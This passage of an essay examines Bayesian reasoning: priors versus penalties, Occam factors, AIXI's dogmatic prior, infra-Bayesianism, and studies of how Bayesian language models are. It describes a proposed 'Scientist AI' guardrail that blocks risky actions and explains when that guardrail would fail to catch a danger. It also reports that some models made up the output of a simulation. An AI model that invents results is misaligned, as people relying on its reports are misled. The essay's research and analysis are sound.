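The first term is the squared error and the second is the penalty. A narrower prior means a heavier penalty. With a single observation y = 10 at x = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the best estimate is 10τ²/(τ² + 1):

| Prior variance | Penalty multiplier | Estimate | 95% range for w | Estimate after 100 observations averaging 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
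| 1 | 1 | 5 | 3.6 to 6.4 | 9.90 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 6.2 to 9.8 | 9.98 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 8.0 to 11.9 | 10.00 |

In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace*, Shalizi argues that most Bayesian statistics really uses the prior to make estimates less sensitive to accidents in the data. This adds some systematic error, and a good method relaxes the prior as data accumulate. Gelman and Shalizi add that priors in applied work can hardly represent beliefs, because most statisticians think all their models are false, so their honest prior probability for the whole set of models would be 0, not 1. They also say that the search for a uniquely correct prior in each situation, which Jaynes pursued, has "an uninspiring track record".

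A Bayesian can use the same equivalence to argue that anybody who uses a penalty has a prior without admitting it. Two non-Bayesians with different penalties will disagree about the same data, just as two Bayesians with different priors do. But a penalty and a prior can produce the same estimate without expressing the same belief. The lasso, another popular penalty, uses the absolute value of w and often sets coefficients to exactly zero. The corresponding prior is a continuous distribution that peaks at zero, so it gives the exact value zero no probability. The lasso estimate can therefore be exactly zero even though the posterior probability of that value is zero.

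By using the word "just" in its heading, the essay also leaves out the rest of the posterior. A penalty gives one number, whereas the posterior also shows how uncertain that number is, which matters to anyone making a decision. This is an advantage, although the uncertainty also depends on the prior. In the table, the 95 per cent ranges for prior variances of 1 and 100 do not overlap.

Priors can also record facts. Suppose the true effects of many similar drugs are known to vary around zero with a variance of 4. A statistician who uses that variance for new drugs of this kind will reduce each measured effect by a fifth, which minimizes the average squared error. Calling such a prior a regularizer is correct but doesn't explain why this amount of regularization is the right one, which follows from the facts about earlier drugs.

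### Occam factors

Bayesians often claim a further advantage, that their method penalizes complicated models automatically. The physicist David MacKay explained this with what he called the Occam factor. To compare models, a Bayesian averages each model's likelihood over its prior instead of using only the best fit. For a model with one adjustable coefficient, the result is roughly

$$P(\text{data} \mid \text{model}) \approx \text{best-fit likelihood} \times \frac{\text{posterior width}}{\text{prior width}}.$$

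The fraction is the Occam factor. A flexible model spreads its probability over many values of the coefficient, most of which fit badly. It therefore loses to a simpler model unless its best fit is good enough to compensate. MacKay thought statisticians should write down models they believe in, however large, without deliberately favouring simple ones, because the calculation already accounts for complexity.

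The trouble is that the comparison between models depends on the width of the prior. Suppose that one model says w is exactly zero and the other lets it vary, and that a single observation gives y = 2, again with a noise variance of 1. If the second model's prior variance is 4, the data favour it by 2.2 to 1. At a variance of 100 they favour the first model by 1.4 to 1, and at 10,000 by about 13.5 to 1. Increasing the variance from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the second model's estimate of w, from 1.98 to 2.00, but it changes the comparison between the models almost tenfold.

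Gelman and Shalizi make this objection in general terms. Where they can, they avoid such comparisons by building a larger model that contains both candidates. For example, voters might choose the party closest to their own position, or they might prefer parties on their side of an issue. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a model in which both considerations matter. MacKay would reply that a variance of 10,000 is a claim about the world, and that people who don't believe it shouldn't use it. This is a fair answer when they know roughly how large the coefficient might be. If they know less than that, the Occam factor depends partly on an arbitrary choice of prior.

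### When more data do not help

The usual reassurance that enough data will swamp the prior holds only if the prior gave the true hypothesis some probability. In the curve-fitting table, the three estimates lie within 0.1 of one another after 100 observations. But the astronomer of 1890 had no prior probability for general relativity.

It can also fail for less obvious reasons. Shalizi cites work by David Freedman and Persi Diaconis showing that a posterior can converge on the wrong model if the prior is badly chosen, even when the data are well behaved. J. L. Doob had proved earlier that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian's prior gives probability zero to failing to find the truth. Shalizi points out that this makes Bayesians certain in advance that they will succeed, but doesn't guarantee that they will. One of his examples is a model that has memorized the first 13,127 observations and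 predicts that they will repeat forever. When it fails, another that memorized the first 26,254 can replace it. A suitable prior can limit the influence of such models, which is again regularization.

Leike and Hutter found a more drastic failure in AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions as well as to predict. For any computable rule of behaviour, their "dogmatic" prior gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives the agent zero reward forever after its first deviation. While the agent obeys, this world makes the same predictions as the normal ones, so no observation counts against it. If its weight is about 99 per cent and rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it will follow any rule that it expects to earn more than that. For example, it might keep predicting only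 every third bit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

Leike and Hutter call the prior unnatural. But it gives every computable environment a positive probability, so a prior can include all of them and still be a bad choice, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural universal computer. The result doesn't affect Solomonoff's guarantee for pure prediction, because there the data don't depend on what the predictor does, whereas an agent has to try an action to learn what it leads to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives added exploration as the remedy. Leike and Hutter warn that one such method requires the agent to try actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

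### Checking the model

Gelman and Shalizi's own remedy for bad priors and missing hypotheses is to simulate new data from the fitted model and check whether they look like the real data. In the curve-fitting example, the prior with variance 1 leads to an estimate of 5. Repeated observations from that fitted model would centre on 5 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the observation of 10 is four standard deviations away. This shows that something is wrong with the model, even if one has no alternative in mind. The prior with variance 4 passes this test, with the observation about 1.5 standard deviations away. It would fail a stricter test, because before the observation it made a value as large as 10 very unlikely.

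Their main example comes from American elections. They fitted a model in which higher income made people more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state, while the states differed in their overall leanings. Graphs of the survey data showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. Bayesian methods were essential for fitting a model with so many parts to small state samples. But they found the better model by looking at the graphs, and never calculated the probability that either model was true.

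They see the same pattern in physics. By the early twentieth century, Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies had made clear that Newtonian physics needed changing, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. They also credit Jaynes with showing how much one can learn when a model fails.

A strict Bayesian would object that people willing to reject all their models must have others in mind, and should add these to the hypothesis space and update as usual. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can include every distribution that might be correct, and that a prior over all the models compatible with what they know would be "a mess we simply could not work with".

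## Whether Bayes is an ideal for reasoners and for AI

On LessWrong, the most common reply to the essay was that strong Bayesianism is a straw man, because a law of reasoning doesn't have to be a method that anyone uses. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018). A toolbox-thinker sees Bayesian updating as one technique among many, good for some problems and bad for others, whereas a law-thinker sees it as a description of the best possible update, which holds even when nobody can compute it. Yudkowsky thinks people need both habits, and that many quarrels start when someone mistakes the description of an ideal for an instruction.

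His main example is a maze. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, but a walker at a fork can't choose it merely because it exists. A walker with a poor memory does better to keep one hand on the left-hand wall, which leads to the exit as long as walls connect the exit to the entrance. If the maze's owner truthfully says that the right-hand turn is on the shortest path, someone following the left-hand rule should still turn left, because switching walls just once may leave them circling an isolated block forever. The idea of a shortest path is still useful, because it shows that there is room for improvement and might inspire somebody to write a phone app that maps the maze.

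Yudkowsky's other example is the ideal heat engine that Sadi Carnot described in 1824. No engine working between the same two temperatures can turn a larger share of its heat into work. For example, at 600 and 300 kelvin the limit is 1 − 300/600, or half. Nobody can build Carnot's engine, but engineers can calculate how far their own engines fall short of it and look for where they lose heat. Yudkowsky writes that, in the same way, no update can have a higher expected score than the Bayesian one, whichever statistical tool produces it.

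The analogy is limited because an expected score is an average weighted by the reasoner's own probabilities. The length of a path doesn't depend on who walks it, and an engineer can measure both temperatures with a thermometer. Someone who already has a prior and likelihoods can't expect to do better than Bayes' theorem, but someone who has only a few rough credences can't yet calculate the average.

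### The oracle exchange

nostalgebraist made a similar objection when a LessWrong commenter cited Yudkowsky's post. If people can't even write most practical problems in the form that the Bayesian laws require, then whether they followed the laws is generally not a well-defined question. nostalgebraist compared the Bayesian argument to quoting a theorem about somebody who has an oracle, which in computer science is an imaginary device that instantly answers questions of a certain kind. Such a theorem gives no strategy to a person without the oracle, and telling that person to get one amounts to telling them to solve a different problem.

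The problem is larger than falling slightly short of an ideal, because putting a problem into Bayesian form takes time and computing power, and so does deciding whether to do it. Nostalgebraist would have no complaint if a genie supplied the right hypothesis space without that work.

The commenter replied with an example from logic. A machine with an oracle that can tell whether any program will ever stop could also decide which statements can be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic. Nobody can build such a machine, but the claim about it is true and useful to logicians, who never meant it as a design for a theorem-prover.

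nostalgebraist agreed, but thought that this refuted only the extreme claim that Bayesian results can't matter to real decisions even indirectly. Any piece of mathematics might turn out to matter indirectly. To say so of Bayes is faint praise, given what Jaynes and others had hoped for it. Was there a specific route by which it helped?

The commenter guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50 to 80 per cent of nontrivial problems about what to believe, and described ways it can do so. Game theorists often assume that players are Bayesian, and the complete class theorems suggest that this assumption loses less generality than one might think. Bayes' theorem can also turn a range of plausible priors into a range of plausible posteriors. Suppose people can't agree whether a theory's prior should be 10 or 50 per cent. If the evidence favours the theory by 1,000 to 1, the posteriors are 99.1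 and 99.9 per cent, so the disagreement hardly matters. If the evidence favours it by only 10 to 1, the posteriors are 53 and 91 per cent.

The third route is a rule called conservation of expected evidence:

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E).$$

The prior must equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities. In Yudkowsky's screening example, 107 women in 1,000 test positive and 8 of them have cancer, while 893 test negative and 2 of them have cancer. The average is 0.107 × 8/107 + 0.893 × 2/893, which is 1 per cent, the same as before the test. So anyone who expects the next piece of evidence, on average, to make them more confident has made a mistake. The commenter compared noticing such a mistake to noticing a contradiction.

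This is the best of the three because a person can apply it to one belief and one test without listing every other hypothesis. But it shows only that something is wrong, and the commenter admitted that it isn't clear what to do next.

By this point the two agreed about a good deal. The commenter granted that the lack of logical omniscience is one reason Bayesianism "is not a complete epistemology", that Jaynes was too ambitious about maximum entropy, and that Yudkowsky had overreached in places. But the commenter still thought strong Bayesianism, as the essay defines it, was a straw man. They had not settled whether Bayes explains why reasoning succeeds when nobody can state the problem in Bayesian form, and its usefulness as a check on some beliefs doesn't establish that it does.

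### Ngo's objection from AI

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), AI safety researcher Richard Ngo criticized strong Bayesianism as the essay defines it. He argued that we can learn little from the Bayesian ideal about human reasoning or advanced AI, because an ideal Bayesian does a different kind of thing from a reasoner.

Ngo compares a Bayesian with Solomonoff's prior to Blockhead, an imaginary machine from the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that could arrive in the next million years. Blockhead would behave like a perfect superintelligence for all that time, but nobody would study it to learn how intelligence works, since it only looks up answers. Ngo thinks the Bayesian is in the same position. To update, it has to simulate how every possible universe would develop up to the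 moment of the observation, and Ngo doesn't count that as thinking.

Ngo also invents a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more Bayesian and Bob keeps stopping her. When she proposes to consider every sceptical hypothesis, including evil demons, because an ideal Bayesian would, Bob tells her not to waste her time. When she offers to calculate her credences to as many digits as possible, he says rough ones are fine. She then suggests giving up predictions, since an ideal Bayesian can update after the evidence comes in. Bob objects that people are biased, and that predicting in advance stops them from making up explanations afterwards. Each time, Bob relies on good sense that he didn't get from the theorem. Ngo concludes that habits such as starting from base rates are worth keeping, but that each should be judged on its own merits.

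Several commenters thought this proved too much. One replied sarcastically that scientists would also have to give up linear approximations and thermodynamics, since both describe limits that no real system reaches. Ngo answered that he had no general rule for telling useful idealizations from useless ones, but that people can easily overrate the best available mathematics when nobody has found a model of intelligence that works well in practice, because proofs look like progress. Ngo's point seems right, and it means the argument has to be about what the Bayesian ideal has helped people do.

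One commenter gave the example of a large company's spelling and grammar checker, which essentially multiplied a prior by evidence, though nobody there remembered this. Reading the code, the commenter found two exponents that had no good reason to differ. Engineers had fitted them separately to data, and the difference seemed to help only because the test data overlapped with the training data. The checker improved after the company removed the overlap and made the exponents equal. Knowing Bayes' theorem helped the commenter find the fault, although the final exponents still weren't 1, the value the theorem requires.

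Another commenter defended Bayes as a useful fiction. Economists model people as acting on beliefs and preferences without assuming that they calculate anything, and the same approach could work for AI systems whose details nobody understands. AI systems that could state their utilities and priors might also find it easier to bargain fairly than to fight. Ngo accepted this defense for very simple models but doubted that Bayes gives much insight into complex ones, where the main task is to understand how the agent thinks.

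### Is coherence the right standard?

Another objection is that even an ideal reasoner might want something other than Bayes. *Contra Yudkowsky’s Ideal Bayesian* argues that if Bayes were like Carnot's engine, no other method could match it on the qualities people most want. One such quality is calibration, which means that about 95 per cent of the events a reasoner calls 95 per cent likely happen. The complete class theorems don't guarantee calibration.

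In the curve-fitting example from the discussion of priors, a prior variance of 1 and a single observation of 10 gave the Bayesian a 95 per cent range of 3.6 to 6.4 for the coefficient. If the true value is 10 and the experiment is repeated many times, ranges calculated this way will practically never contain it. The classical range, the observation plus or minus 1.96, will contain the true value 95 per cent of the time whatever that value is. Yet the Bayesian is coherent and was sure beforehand of being well calibrated.

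A Bayesian reader answered that classical statistics allows any function of the data as an estimate and has no single rule for choosing which good properties an estimate should have, whereas Bayes narrows the choice to a much smaller set that is usually good enough. This is a strong practical argument for Bayes as a very good toolbox, but not for Bayes as an ideal.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Other researchers still seek a mathematical ideal of reasoning but have changed the Bayesian one. Vanessa Kosoy and a pseudonymous co-author, Diffractor, introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose hypothesis space doesn't contain the true world. They replace each single probability distribution with a set of distributions, so a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an astronomer in 1890 could hold that Mercury may do anything but that the other planets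 obey Newton's laws to within observational error. The agent chooses the action with the best expected result in the worst case the set allows.

Updating such a set is harder than it looks. Suppose an urn, made famous by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player names red or blue before a ball is drawn, and wins a dollar if the ball is yellow or the named color. Naming blue gives a two-thirds chance of winning, because 60 of the 90 balls are blue or yellow. Naming red may give only a one-third chance, because there may be no yellow balls.

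Now someone draws a ball and announces that it isn't yellow. If the player updates each distribution separately, the probability of blue could be as low as zero, while the probability of red is at least one third. A cautious player would switch to red and abandon the plan that was better at the start. Kosoy and Diffractor avoid this by attaching to each distribution a record of what the agent would have won in the cases the evidence has ruled out. If there are y yellow balls, a bet on blue is worth (60 − y)/90 + y/90, which is always two thirds. A bet on red is worth 30/90 + y/90, which can be as low as one third, so the player stays with blue.

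If one of its partial hypotheses is true, an infra-Bayesian agent can, under suitable conditions, learn to do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. This answers the complaint that Bayesian guarantees fail when the truth isn't among the agent's hypotheses. But someone still has to choose the sets of distributions, and the worst-case rule can make an agent extremely cautious. If a set includes a world where every action is equally disastrous, the agent has no reason under this rule to prefer any action. The theory also doesn't explain how a person with a few rough credences should choose a set.

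### Scientist AI

In 2025 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues used a more traditional Bayesian ideal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to those that fit the data well and have short descriptions. Neural networks would approximate this average, and more computing power should make the approximation more accurate.

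The proposal would also use such a system as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's planned action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but an action is harmless under one and has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster under the other. A system that picks one theory might allow the action. The Bayesian average, with the theories weighted equally, is 20 per cent, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent would block it.

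This meets Ngo's demand that each Bayesian habit be justified, because averaging has a clear purpose here. But if neither theory predicts a danger, the average will be low and the guardrail will allow the action. Safety therefore depends heavily on the part that generates theories, which Bayes' theorem doesn't supply.

### How Bayesian are language models?

Researchers have tested whether AI systems are Bayesian in practice, which is a separate question from whether they should be. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested for a property related to conservation of expected evidence. The researchers showed models 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. Flips that a model makes up contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. Most models passed over 25 made-up flips, with GPT-4 the main exception,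 but they failed more often over 100. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in a prompt isn't Bayesian. The models they tested are now old, and they acknowledged that even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long sequence.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared the changes in language models' probabilities after new evidence with the changes that Bayes' theorem implies, given each model's own likelihoods. The correlation between the two rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen model with about 15 billion parameters. But every model updated too little, and even the Qwen model's updates were only about half the expected size.

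Training can help. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to each of 624 simulated users, whose preferences they could learn only from the users' choices over five rounds. A program that applied Bayes' theorem exactly was right 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Human volunteers, who saw only some of the users, went from 39 to 47 per cent. The researchers then trained some models on the right answers and others on the Bayesian program's guesses, many of which were wrong:

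| Model | Untrained, rounds 1 and 5 | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the right answers, and the skill carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping for real products. But a model could learn to imitate the guesses without having anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside the Gemma models. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers, more accurately in the model trained on Bayesian guesses. Altering these estimates changed that model's recommendations,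 and transplanting them into the model trained on right answers made the second model more Bayesian, though not fully. The beliefs therefore seem to partly determine the recommendations. However, no single layer accounted for the whole effect, and more accurate internal beliefs did not by themselves predict more Bayesian choices.

Newer models can do much of this without special training. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for probabilities of related future events and checked the answers for Dutch books. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, most of the tests found violations in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions together, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B in one. The results from separate conversations resemble the California example, where a person gave sensible answers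 on different days that didn't fit together.

They then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and told the models the prior and the exact probabilities behind each result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program. In a harder version, with no exact formula for the likelihoods, models recognized that they needed a simulation but made up its output. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the Bayesian program. Stronger models have come out since, so these results probably understate what AI can now do.

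In the protein worlds, the prompt supplies the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods, so researchers can check what a model does against what it should do. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions about animals, where no prompt could list every possibility. They let the model drop and add animals after each question, and called this a necessary departure from strict Bayesian updating. They could check whether the model divided its probability consistently among the animals on its current list, but Bayes' theorem provided no standard for which animals it should have added.
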